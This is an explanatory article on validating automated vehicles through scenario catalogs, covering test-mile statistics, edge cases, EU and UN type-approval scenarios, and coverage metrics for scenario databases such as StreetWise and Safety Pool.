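# Scenario catalogs and edge cases in validating self-driving cars and software agents

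## Why self-driving cars are tested on scenarios

Scenario-based testing is one of the main methods for checking whether a self-driving car is safe. Engineers describe a traffic situation and how it unfolds, reproduce it in a simulator or on a test track, and watch what the car does. The description is called a scenario, and an organized collection of scenarios meant to represent what the car will meet in use is called a scenario catalog. A standard entry is the cut-in, in which a car is driving along a motorway at a steady speed and a vehicle in the next lane moves into the gap ahead of it. If the gap is short and the vehicle cutting in is slow, the car behind has to brake at once.

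A software agent is an AI system that pursues a task by acting on websites, files, code or online services. If someone asks it for a train ticket, for example, it opens the site, fills in the form and pays. If the confirmation page never loads after the agent submits the card details, the bank may or may not have taken the money, and trying again might buy a second ticket. A car moves through physical space and often has a fraction of a second to react, while an agent handles text, images of screens and the replies of other programs, and can usually wait before its next step. Somebody may have redesigned the site overnight. An agent's mistakes tend to be things like duplicate payments or deleted files rather than collisions.

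Anyone who has driven on a motorway or shopped online could have listed both events in outline, but each event has many versions. The cut-in may happen at 40 km/h or at 130, in fog, or with a trailer whose load hides its indicator. The checkout may fail before or after the railway reserves the seat. A list of outlines can look complete and still lack the version that does harm. The car industry adopted scenario catalogs anyway, because the obvious alternative, driving the car until there is enough evidence that it is safe, would take an impractical amount of driving.

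### The arithmetic of test miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research institute RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more often than human drivers. The benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Call F the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. If the cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, F would be 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and the question becomes how large n must be before a clean record would be a fluke, with a chance of only 5 percent:

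(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ −ln(0.05) / F

The last step works because ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F when F is tiny. Since −ln(0.05) is about 3.00, n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. This is the zero-failure bound, which for 95 percent confidence is roughly three divided by the failure rate. The confidence level means that cars as deadly as human drivers would drive that far without a death only one time in twenty, not that the tested cars have a 95 percent chance of being safe.

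The calculation assumes that every mile is equally risky and independent of the others. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that both assumptions can fail because developers update the software and the surroundings change, although they accept the model as a useful approximation. The test miles must also resemble the miles the cars will later drive, so a test without deaths in dry Arizona is poor evidence of safety in snow. The calculation also requires that nobody die during the test. If one person does, the version of the formula that allows for failures raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

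Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take even more driving. Kalra and Paddock found that testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Showing that the cars are 20 percent safer than people, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, takes 11 billion miles. More common kinds of harm require far fewer miles. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the zero-failure bound falls to 3.9 million miles, or two months. So the objection to test miles applies to rare and severe events, which are the ones people most want to rule out.

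Ten years later, the robotaxi company Waymo has nearly covered that distance, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The benchmark has hardly changed. *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, from the US road safety agency NHTSA, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, for which the formula gives 272 million miles. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately. It has driven far enough for a result on injuries, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. But that evidence came in after the cars were on the road, and it pools many software versions in cities with hardly any snow. A developer deciding whether to release next month's version needs evidence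 more quickly.

### The same cut-in at three levels

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, judged it uneconomic to validate highly automated cars by distance driven and proposed deliberately varying the test situations instead. They described scenarios at three levels, because safety experts discuss hazards in ordinary language while a simulator needs a number for everything: functional (in words), logical (as ranges of values) and concrete (as fixed values). These terms are now common in the field.

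Here is the cut-in at each level. The choice of parameters follows common practice; the numbers are only illustrative.

| Level | Description of the cut-in |
| --- | --- |
| Functional | The car under test drives at constant speed on a motorway. A slower car in the adjacent lane changes into its lane, just ahead. |
| Logical | Speed of the car under test: 80–130 km/h. Speed of the other car: 60–120 km/h. Gap when the lane change begins: 5–60 m. Duration of the lane change: 2–6 s. |
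| Concrete | Speed of the car under test: 110 km/h. Speed of the other car: 90 km/h. Gap: 20 m. Duration: 4 s. |

In the concrete version, the car under test closes on the other at 20 km/h, or about 5.6 metres per second, so it has 3.6 seconds before it reaches the other car. A simulator can run this version, and engineers make it a test case by adding a pass/fail criterion, such as that the cars must not touch.

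Mathematically, a logical scenario with n parameters is a box in n-dimensional space. *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) writes it as a set of pairs (ψᵢ, [aᵢ, bᵢ]), each made up of a parameter and its permitted range. A concrete scenario gives each parameter one value xᵢ from its range, so it is a single point in the box. Engineers may also attach probabilities to the ranges, as *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) notes, so that a simulator samples common values more often than unusual ones.

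The box holds infinitely many points, so testers can only run a sample of them. Trying ten values of each parameter already takes 10,000 runs for the four parameters in the table, and would take ten billion for ten parameters. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, observe that any grid leaves gaps that can contain a safety violation, and that sampling by real-world frequency can leave out the rare combinations that turn out to be critical. Testers often assume that a small change in a parameter makes a small change in the outcome, which would let them use one run to predict the results of similar ones. That assumption is doubtful for a car that uses machine learning to recognize objects, because a slight change in a camera image can change how the system classifies an object.

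*The ConScenD Dataset* (Tenbrock, König and colleagues, 2021) took its ranges from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorway traffic that covers more than 16 hours, six sites around Cologne and about 110,000 vehicles. It extracted more than 340 concrete scenarios of two kinds, cut-ins and braking by the car in front. These scenarios are more realistic than an expert's guesses would be, but the recordings contained no crossing pedestrians, no accidents, few if any vehicles standing in the lane, and no case in which the car in front braked to a standstill. Sixteen hours of normal traffic can show what ordinary cut-ins look like, but is unlikely to include a fatal one.

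### The limits of the domain, and what lies in the tail

A scenario catalog has to cover only the car's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions for which its makers designed it. An ODD can be narrow. Tenbrock and colleagues describe how the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, in its original form, limited the system to 60 km/h on roads that were closed to pedestrians and cyclists and had a physical separation. A robotaxi's ODD may be a whole city at all hours. An ODD sets the limits of what must be covered but does not list the situations that can occur within them.

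An edge case is a situation that a system's design, training or testing did not adequately cover, whether or not people find it unusual. This definition extends a criterion from *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, a 2026 essay by Koopman, an engineer with some thirty years in the field, who asks whether the situation is under-represented in the training data. Koopman rejects the everyday use of the phrase to mean something bizarre, which companies sometimes rely on to excuse an embarrassing incident. Bright yellow raincoats are not unusual to people, but an early perception system that Koopman's team examined had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

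An edge case can consist entirely of familiar objects. Any good training set includes people, poles and stop signs. If a person is resting a hand on a fixed signpost, the car should stop, let them cross if they mean to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign around. A catalog of individual objects will include all three and still miss this situation, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of objects.

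Most combinations are rare, but there are so many that together they are common enough to matter. This is called the long tail, or heavy tail. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100,000 kinds of odd event and each occurs once in 100 million miles. A fleet would then meet one of them about every thousand miles. After 100 million test miles, it would still not have met about 37 percent of the kinds, by the same arithmetic as the zero-failure bound, and it would still be meeting a new kind about every 2,700 miles. Koopman concludes that developers cannot catch every edge case and should instead ask whether they can catch enough of them for people to accept the risk from the rest.

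Testing rare scenarios may do little to make a car safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems by E. Adams, who found that over 60 percent of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of normal operation. A team that tests exotic scenarios may fix many such faults and leave the car barely safer, while ordinary driving reveals the common faults. In their analysis, neither method is always better. Scenario testing is suited to finding faults, while driving, or random sampling that mimics it, is suited to estimating how often the finished car will fail. Test results from a scenario catalog can't establish a car's failure rate, even if it passes every scenario, unless testers also know how often each scenario occurs and how much of real traffic the catalog leaves out.

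### Known and unknown, hazardous or not

ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, gives engineers a way to describe what a catalog leaves out. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the hazards that remain when the sensors work to specification and the software runs as written, but the car still misjudges the situation. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether the car's behavior in them creates a hazard.

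| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Area 1: a cut-in with a wide gap, in which tests show that the car slows in time | Area 2: a cut-in with a short gap in heavy rain, in which tests show that the car brakes too late |
| Unknown | Area 4: situations that nobody has considered and that the car would handle anyway | Area 3: situations that nobody has considered and that the car would handle badly |

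To address known hazards, developers improve the braking, for example, or narrow the ODD so that the car no longer drives itself in heavy rain. They then test again to confirm that the scenario has become harmless. They search for unknown hazards through long drives, simulations with randomly varied parameters, and reports of other people's accidents. Each hazardous scenario they find moves from the unknown row to the known one, where they can fix it. Testing aims to shrink the unknown hazardous area until the developers can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They have to argue this because they cannot measure the area directly.

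The areas also depend on the car, since a software update can make a harmless cut-in hazardous even if the traffic stays the same. Neurohr and colleagues warn that a set of scenarios that is complete when engineers draw it up may be incomplete by the time the car reaches the road, because new kinds of vehicle appear, legislators change the traffic rules, and human drivers behave differently once they share the road with automated cars. They therefore regard constant monitoring of the cars in use, and a process for updating the scenarios, as an unavoidable part of the method.

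## The traffic scenarios that European and UN rules require

A developer that picks its own test scenarios can pick ones its car passes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) limits this by requiring some scenarios and making the developer justify the rest to an outside assessor. It applies to fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area, travel a fixed route between two hubs, or park themselves. Before a manufacturer may sell such a vehicle in the EU, an approval authority examines one example of the type, a procedure called type approval.

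*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026, mainly to prepare for self-parking cars in unlimited numbers. Other fully automated vehicles are still limited to 1,500 registrations per type per year. The amendment added a diagram to the general list of scenarios but otherwise left it unchanged.

### A short list and a duty to extend it

The list is in Annex III, and a manufacturer must use every entry that is relevant to its vehicle's ODD. These entries have the most precise requirements:

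| Situation | What the vehicle must do |
| --- | --- |
| Turning into or across traffic that has right of way | Leave the other drivers enough time to react for 1.5 s and then brake no harder than 3 m/s² |
| The vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can | Avoid a collision, provided that no other vehicle has cut in |
| A vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian enters the lane ahead | Avoid a collision if the time to collision is above a calculated threshold |
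| A pedestrian or cyclist crosses in plain view, in town or on a country road | Avoid a collision at speeds up to 60 km/h, if the pedestrian moves at 5 km/h or less, or the cyclist at 15 km/h or less |
| A pedestrian or cyclist crosses from behind an obstruction | Cut the speed at impact by at least 20 km/h |

For lane changes, the Commission refers to the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, but it describes other scenarios mostly in plain words. At a toll station, for example, the vehicle must choose the proper gate and adapt its speed.

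Some of the limits are tight. The rule on crossing pedestrians, for example, does not cover a child running across the road at 10 km/h. If the vehicle can no longer avoid the child, it may reduce the force of the impact instead, but only if the manufacturer can show that this makes people safer. A manufacturer may also replace the listed numbers with its own, but it must then document its assumptions and support them with data from in-service monitoring, the collection of safety evidence from vehicles in use.

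The manufacturer must generate further scenarios to cover "reasonably foreseeable critical situations" in the ODD, including failures, and explain its method to the authority. According to an appendix, the manufacturer can work from data, by finding and classifying situations in recordings, or from knowledge, by having experts search systematically for hazards.

One of the appendix's examples of an object is a shopping cart. The manufacturer of a self-parking car would first list what a cart can do, such as stand in the lane or roll into it. It would then have to decide on the right response itself, because the Commission's sample table of responses has no row for carts, animals or debris, although braking seems a safe choice. Next it would make the ordinary case extreme, perhaps with a cart rolling down a ramp from between two parked vans in poor light, and add a failure, such as a dead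 camera. Finally it would choose speeds and distances and give evidence for them. For critical scenarios, these values should not be limited to those in existing databases, which is sensible given how little sixteen hours of motorway recordings could show about accidents.

The word "foreseeable" is the weak point. The Commission defines critical scenarios partly in terms of edge cases, which it describes as unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability. Manufacturers therefore have to foresee unexpected conditions up to some limit, which the regulation does not specify. The definition also wrongly ties edge cases to rarity, as Koopman's example of yellow raincoats shows.

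The rules also set no numerical threshold for how complete the scenarios must be. The authority reads the manufacturer's documents, audits its safety management and makes spot checks. The rules give an indicative risk target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, but under the zero-failure bound, demonstrating it would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death, or 34 years for a hundred vehicles running day and night. Approval therefore depends in practice on whether the authority finds the manufacturer's reasoning convincing.

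### The cut-in rule in numbers

Time to collision is the distance between two vehicles divided by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. For a cut-in, the European Commission measures it at the moment when the other vehicle is more than 30 cm into the lane. The automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision is above

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the closing speed, β the strongest deceleration the vehicle can use, ρ the delay before it starts to brake, and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force.

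The formula follows from the distance needed to brake. During the delay, the gap shrinks by vρ. While the braking force builds up, it averages about half its full strength, which adds roughly as much distance as driving unbraked for half that time, or vτ/2. Full braking then removes the closing speed over a distance of v²/(2β). Adding the three distances and dividing by v gives the threshold.

The threshold at a closing speed of 60 km/h (16.67 metres per second), with β = 6 m/s², ρ = 0.1 s and τ = 0.3 s, is 1.39 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 27 metres. The automated vehicle fails if it collides with a vehicle that cuts in 28 metres ahead, but a collision after a cut-in at 26 metres does not break this rule. The cut-in in the previous section is far easier because the closing speed was 20 km/h. The threshold there is 0.71 seconds, so the car must avoid a collision at any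 gap over about 4 metres.

For a shuttle with standing or unbelted passengers, the Commission assumes a deceleration of only 2.4 m/s², which raises the threshold at 60 km/h to 3.63 seconds, or about 60 metres. If a pedestrian or cyclist is in the way, the assumed deceleration goes back to 6 m/s², even with such passengers aboard. The Commission evidently accepts more risk of hitting another vehicle to protect passengers from hard braking, but not more risk of hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. A fixed rule at least makes public how the Commission weighs these people's safety.

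The rule applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in, so it may not cover a motorcycle that suddenly pulls out from behind a lorry. Bad weather does not exempt the manufacturer. No car can brake at 6 m/s² on ice, so the manufacturer would have to make the car drive more slowly there or exclude ice from the ODD.

Neither rule covers a driver who cuts in and immediately brakes hard, for example to catch an exit. The formula assumes that the other vehicle keeps its speed, and the rule about a vehicle braking in front excludes cut-ins. The formula also leaves out third vehicles and how often each kind of cut-in happens, and it assumes that the sensors have recognized what is cutting in. The manufacturer's general duty to cover foreseeable situations still applies in all these cases, but it sets no number that an authority could use to fail the car.

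### Car parks, where the list can be stricter

For self-parking cars, the European Commission added a separate list of seventeen test scenarios in seven groups. Testers place an object in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, including behind a curve, at the top of a ramp and in the middle of a parking space. They also use fault injection, which means deliberately causing errors to see how a system responds. They cover a sensor, cut the wireless link and create a fault in the car park's equipment.

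Here the car must avoid all collisions with anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path, and the cut-in formula does not apply. The Commission can require this because the car may not exceed 30 km/h, and from that speed it can stop in about 8 metres if it brakes as the formula assumes. A fixed list can include much stricter requirements in a small, slow domain where stopping is nearly always safe.

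Even so, the Commission calls these "basic test cases". The authority can add scenarios from the ODD and decides what counts as a pass. The manufacturer specifies the smallest vulnerable road user that its system can detect, and that becomes the test object. A system that cannot detect a crawling toddler might therefore be tested with a larger dummy, unless the authority noticed and insisted on a smaller one.

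### The UN catalog that nobody built

A single scenario catalog for every country would spare manufacturers from proving the same thing repeatedly. In a presentation on certifying automated vehicles, Balcombe (2020) called a common international database the ideal. But because time was short and scenarios differ between territories, Balcombe suggested that manufacturers might start with their own databases, which could be merged later.

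In June 2019 the United Kingdom presented its Multi-User Scenario Catalogue, or MUSICC, to the vehicle standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose members extend well beyond Europe. According to the session reports in UNECE's *Multi-User Scenario Catalogue for CAVs (MUSICC)* (2019), the UK wanted UNECE to store a catalog for the simulations and physical tests used in certification. Manufacturers had their own databases, and the UK argued that regulators might need an independent one. France supported the idea, and Japan's co-chair of the UN group on validation methods replied that the forum already shared this vision. Germany was interested but warned that setting up a database was difficult.

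The French transport ministry's department for infrastructure and mobility still expected the validation group to produce a catalog (DGITM, 2022). By November 2023 the group had decided against it for lack of time, and it also expected a catalog to be hard to maintain. The UK itself was no longer sure that UNECE needed its own database. Other groups had since built catalogs, and the UK asked who would be responsible for maintaining a UN one.

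The forum's working party on automated vehicles held a workshop on the question in May 2024. GlobalAutoRegs (2024), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists papers for the workshop from France, the UK and Japan. Further workshops did not settle the question, and in June 2025 the working party noted "no full consensus" on the need for a database, according to UNECE's *Summary of the GRVA administrative consolidation meeting on scenarios* (2025). By that November, according to UNECE's *Scenario-based assessments*, participants had turned to a tool for sharing information that would help others write scenarios.

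Only a task force on exchanging such information remains, and it is due to meet for the first time on 17 December 2026. UNECE's *Proposal of terms of reference for the task force* allows it to work on how countries share knowledge but bars it from proposing a regulatory catalog or scenarios for use in regulations. An earlier proposal for the group, UNECE's *Exchange of Scenario-Relevant Information*, indicates the kind of material countries might exchange, such as building blocks of the driving task and findings from incident investigations.

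Most of the recorded objections to a shared catalog were practical, and hardly anyone argued that it would be useless. Governments could not agree on who would build it, keep it current and decide how authorities should use it. After seven years, they settled for exchanging the material for building one.

### Approval by argument and monitoring

In June 2026 the same forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185, which covers automated driving systems much more broadly than the EU's rules do. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it cannot take effect if more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months. A companion text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, belongs to a separate agreement whose membership partly overlaps with the first. Its members include the United States, where manufacturers certify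 their own vehicles.

Neither text includes the kind of list the UK had in mind. When the drafts came before the forum in March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that they rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on three other things. UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026) names these as the safety management system, the safety case, and in-service monitoring and reporting. A safety management system is the set of procedures a company uses to find and handle risks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Manufacturers have to support the safety case with simulation, track tests and real driving, and the standard to meet is a competent and careful human driver.

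The authority then runs its own confirmatory tests to check the manufacturer's evidence. According to the European Commission's *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026), the choice of tests depends on what the system does, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case, so there is no fixed list. The tests can be virtual, and can take place inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its robotaxi handles cut-ins in moderate rain. An assessor might test a cut-in in moderate rain, then one in the heaviest rain the ODD allows, and then simulate snow to see whether the car detects that it should not be driving.

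If assessors choose tests only from the safety case, their tests will miss any situation the manufacturer overlooked. *Approval of the manufacturer's test scenarios* (2026), a proposal from the engineering standards body SAE, lets an assessor point out situations missing from the evidence and ask for more tests or variations on those already run. How much this helps is limited by the assessor's imagination and experience. The assessors' guide was also unfinished in autumn 2026, with adoption planned for March 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK listed inconsistencies in the regulation itself at the end of September, including requirements with no instructions on how to assess them.

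The EU and the UN both legally require in-service monitoring, which is meant to catch what everyone missed beforehand. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes continuous monitoring and reporting by the manufacturer, with a device in each vehicle to store safety data. Under the EU's regulation, such a device must log collisions, emergency maneuvers, failures, aborted lane changes and requests to a remote operator, each with the time, the position and the software version.

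A vehicle can log only the events it detects. If a car runs a red light without detecting the violation, it has no collision or emergency maneuver to record, so someone else, such as the police or a passer-by, has to report it. The EU's definition of monitoring includes data from other sources, so a manufacturer can't defend itself by saying that its own logs showed no violation.

Regulators are also looking for warning signs that appear before anyone gets hurt. Research that the European Commission submitted to the UN group in October 2026 tested two possible warning signs on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Time to collision, the measure in the EU's cut-in rule, scored 0.832. Either would be useful for spotting trends across a fleet,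 but both depend on another road user being nearby, so they would be of little help with a car that breaks a rule on an empty street.

### What fixed scenarios are good for

A fixed scenario tests every manufacturer's system under the same conditions. If two shuttles face a cut-in at 1.7 seconds, an authority with few specialists can see whether each one hits the other car. It's much harder to compare two safety cases of several hundred pages each. A fixed scenario also sets a minimum that manufacturers can't argue their way out of. DGITM (2025) supports about ten "essential" scenarios, common to all uses and mostly with exact values, that every system must face in a test. The French ministry wants these in addition to generated scenarios and feedback from vehicles in use.

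An engineer who knows a published test's closing speeds and usual dummy can tune the brakes for exactly those conditions. A good score would then be weak evidence of how the car would respond to a trailer at an odd angle. Small unannounced variations make such tuning harder, but they also make results somewhat harder to compare.

Gaps in the scenario lists are the more serious problem. *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems*, from the same ministry, notes that the EU's scenarios mainly involve two actors, the automated vehicle and one other. It proposes adding vehicles that hide someone from view or block the automated vehicle's intended maneuver. Each addition creates more combinations, so any list must leave some out. Lists also become outdated. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023), a report for the UK government on low-speed vehicles,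 advised against prescriptive approval partly because the technology was changing so fast.

China's delegate told the UN forum that the country's national rules build on the global text but add more detailed provisions. China's mandatory standard takes effect for new vehicle types in July 2027.

A short fixed list seems well justified as a minimum, because it costs little to run and a vehicle that fails an ordinary cut-in should not be on the road, regardless of its safety case. The same list is weak evidence that a vehicle can handle everything else, and under the UN's approach the manufacturer has to supply that evidence. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by Foretellix, which has a commercial interest in scenario testing, reads Regulation No. 185 more strictly, as requiring proof of coverage, meaning the share of a defined space of situations that the tests represent. Even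 on that reading, each manufacturer would define the space for itself, so two companies could both report 95 percent coverage of very different sets of situations.

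## How complete a scenario database can be

A manufacturer that has to justify its choice of scenarios can take some of them from a scenario database, a searchable collection that other people have filled. StreetWise, from the Dutch research organization TNO, consists mainly of scenarios that software extracts from recorded driving. The Safety Pool database, from WMG at the University of Warwick and the company Deepen AI, held more than 250,000 scenarios by early 2023, some drawn from data and some from experts' reasoning about how a car could fail. Neither database has been proven complete, but researchers have found ways to measure what a database covers and, to some extent, estimate what it lacks.

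### From recordings to entries

StreetWise starts from object-level data, which software produces by converting camera and radar signals into a list of road users, each with a type, position, speed and heading. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (de Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues, 2024) explains that such data take up about a hundredth of the space of raw recordings and do not depend on the make of sensor. TNO's algorithms search the data for activities, such as braking, changing lanes or entering a tunnel, and combine activities that belong together into scenarios. Scenarios can overlap. If a vehicle overtakes the recording car in a tunnel, the software finds five: the other vehicle pulls out from behind, it overtakes, it cuts in ahead, the gap between the two then opens, and the recording car drives through a tunnel throughout.

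The software reduces each scenario to a few parameters and attaches tags to it. The tags form trees, so "driving forward" branches into accelerating, keeping speed and decelerating. A scenario belongs to a category, such as cut-ins, if it has all of that category's tags. TNO grades the maturity of categories on a five-level scale. The lowest level is for something a researcher noticed on the way to work, and the highest is for a category with a stable definition and accurate statistics. In 2024 the software could recognize dozens of categories, which accounted for most of what happens on motorways but much less of city traffic.

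StreetWise processes the uneventful stretches of a drive as well as the alarming ones, so TNO can count how often each category occurs and how its speeds and gaps vary. It uses these counts to estimate risk:

Risk(C) = E[n] × ∫ h(S) · R(S) · p(S) dS

Here E[n] is the expected number of scenarios of category C per hour of driving. For each version S of the scenario, p(S) is how common that version is, R(S) is 1 if a simulation of it ends in a collision and 0 if not, and h(S) is the chance that the collision causes the kind of harm in question. Suppose a car meets two cut-ins an hour, one in a million ends in a collision, and one in a hundred of those collisions is fatal. Cut-ins then contribute 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, a fifth of the EU's indicative target. Adding up the categories gives an upper limit on their joint risk, because a situation that falls into two categories is counted twice.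 The sum leaves out any situation that belongs to no category, however dangerous it is.

The EU's rules don't define "reasonably foreseeable" numerically, but the same counts can be used to do so. De Gelder and colleagues propose choosing a threshold rate, then widening a scenario's parameter ranges until anything outside them occurs less often than that. With two cut-ins an hour and a threshold of one per 10,000 hours, the ranges must include all but one in 20,000 cut-ins. Few databases will hold enough cut-ins to estimate such limits directly, so TNO also suggests extrapolating with extreme value theory, the statistics of the far ends of distributions. Somebody would still have to choose the threshold, which seems bound to be a political decision.

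### Entries chosen to make cars fail

Safety Pool puts more weight on failures. In *Safety Pool Scenario Database explained*, James (2023) interviewed Siddartha Khastgir, who heads verification and validation at WMG. WMG's researchers look for trends in accident databases, insurance claims and recorded driving, and analyze a system's design to find how it could fail. Entries are logical scenarios, with a range for each parameter. A user searches for scenarios that fit the car's ODD, and an algorithm then picks values likely to make the car fail. The scenario description language has two levels of detail, so that a regulator can read an entry and a simulator can run it.

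More than 500 organizations had enrolled by early 2023. Part of the database is open to all of them. To use the rest, an organization must earn credits by contributing its own scenarios, which are scored on quality and quantity. It cannot buy access. This gives companies a reason to share. Because the scoring also considers uniqueness, submitting many near-copies of the same cut-in should earn little credit.

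A collection that favors failures helps find faults, but it can't show how often anything happens on the road, so a developer would need frequencies from another source to use it for a risk estimate like TNO's. Khastgir does not present the database as complete. In the interview, he rejects the idea of a "golden set" of scenarios for all cars because each car needs tests that suit its ODD and design. He says the biggest challenge is making sure that the entries for an ODD are complete and representative.

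The figure of 250,000 scenarios is weak evidence of completeness. In an experiment at TNO, software extracted about 237,000 scenarios from the sixteen hours of German motorway footage in highD, and they all belonged to ten categories.

### What a coverage percentage measures

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) reported that experiment in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*. They took each of 109,986 vehicles in turn as the ego vehicle, meaning the one from whose position the software describes the scene, and assumed it could see everything within 100 metres. The most common category by far was following a vehicle that keeps its speed, with 102,308 scenarios. There were 2,992 cut-ins and 819 merges into a gap between two vehicles.

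De Gelder and colleagues distinguish whether the scenarios in a database cover the ODD from whether its categories account for everything in the recordings. People often confuse these two questions, but a database can do well on either and badly on the other.

For the ODD, they start with a list of tags that describe its relevant features, pair every tag with every category, and count the scenarios in each pairing:

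coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

N is the number of scenarios in a pairing, the sum runs over all pairings, and n is the number of examples the engineers want of each pairing. Because no pairing can count for more than n, extra examples of common pairings cannot make up for missing examples of rare ones. If there are only two pairings, with 1,000 examples of one and 2 of the other, and n is 10, coverage is (10 + 2) / 20, or 60 percent.

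The experiment used 18 tags for the type, position, relative speed and maneuvers of the surrounding vehicles, which makes 180 pairings. Coverage was 100 percent for n = 10 and, based on the published counts, about 97 percent for n = 100. The rarest pairing, in which the ego vehicle changed lanes ahead of another vehicle while a nearby vehicle moved to the right, had 12 examples.

Despite the score of 100 percent, Tenbrock and colleagues found no accidents, no crossing pedestrians and no car in front that braked to a standstill in these recordings. The tags did not include pedestrians or accidents. They did include braking, and 20,351 scenarios were in the category for a braking car in front, but the tag does not distinguish a touch of the brakes from a full stop. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) object more generally, in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for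 Automated Highway Driving Functions*, that the method depends heavily on expert knowledge and cannot detect unknown scenarios that the tags don't describe.

Three further metrics address the question about the recordings. The simplest is the share of moments when at least one scenario is under way, which was about 75 percent in the experiment. In the remaining quarter, either no other vehicle was doing anything that fitted the ten categories or there was no other vehicle. De Gelder and colleagues note that adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would raise the score to 100 percent. That category is sensible, but a single category such as "driving on a motorway" would also score 100 percent while leaving out the details an engineer needs. Faulty software can also inflate the score by detecting scenarios that did not happen.

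Vague categories are less likely to score well if the metric counts road users instead of moments. De Gelder and colleagues drew an imaginary box around the ego vehicle and calculated what share of the vehicles that entered it played a main part in some scenario. All of them did when the box covered only the ego vehicle's lane and reached 10 metres ahead. At 15 metres some did not, because the second vehicle ahead is also that close in a traffic jam. The share dropped substantially when the box included neighboring lanes or the road behind, and vehicles two lanes away never played a main part.

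The last metric also accounts for time. If a lorry spends ten seconds inside the box and belongs to an overtaking scenario for four of those seconds, it counts as 0.4, and the metric is the average over all vehicles. This catches scenarios that include a vehicle only once it has moved away.

Low scores like these help engineers find gaps. For example, none of the ten categories describes two cars moving into the same middle lane from opposite sides, and an engineer who asked why vehicles two lanes away never counted might well think of it. But each category added to account for the recordings must be paired with every tag, and the new pairings may have few examples, so coverage of the ODD tends to fall. De Gelder and colleagues leave open what scores would be good enough. They also point out that a car has to cope with the conditions it actually meets, which may differ from its ODD, and that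 nobody has yet worked out how to measure that difference.

### The total has to come from somewhere

SUNRISE, an EU-funded project on safety assurance, has since compared these metrics with others. Its review, *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes coverage from five other properties: how critical, complex and common scenarios are, how much they differ from one another, and how completely each one is described. It sorts the coverage metrics by whether they give a percentage and whether 100 percent is achievable.

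Some metrics have no upper limit. Researchers can count the distinct sequences of maneuvers in their recordings and watch the count level off as they add data, but they do not know where it would stop. Another approach treats each recorded scenario as a small region in the space of possible parameter values and uses the growth of the covered space to estimate how large it could become. This gives a percentage, but under the approach's assumptions, the percentage would reach 100 only with infinite data. Metrics that can reach 100 percent, such as those that count tags or predefined states of the system, need a list drawn up beforehand.

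A completeness score is a percentage of a total, and nobody knows the total number of situations that can occur on the road. A database can therefore score 100 percent only against a list that people have defined themselves, and an event missing from that list doesn't affect the score.

The review found even less agreement on completeness, which has no commonly accepted definition or measure. It defines a complete scenario description as one that contains all the information needed to analyze the scenario. The information needed depends on the car. For example, if a car's system reacts differently to vehicles of different colors, a complete description must include their color.

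### Estimating what nobody has recorded

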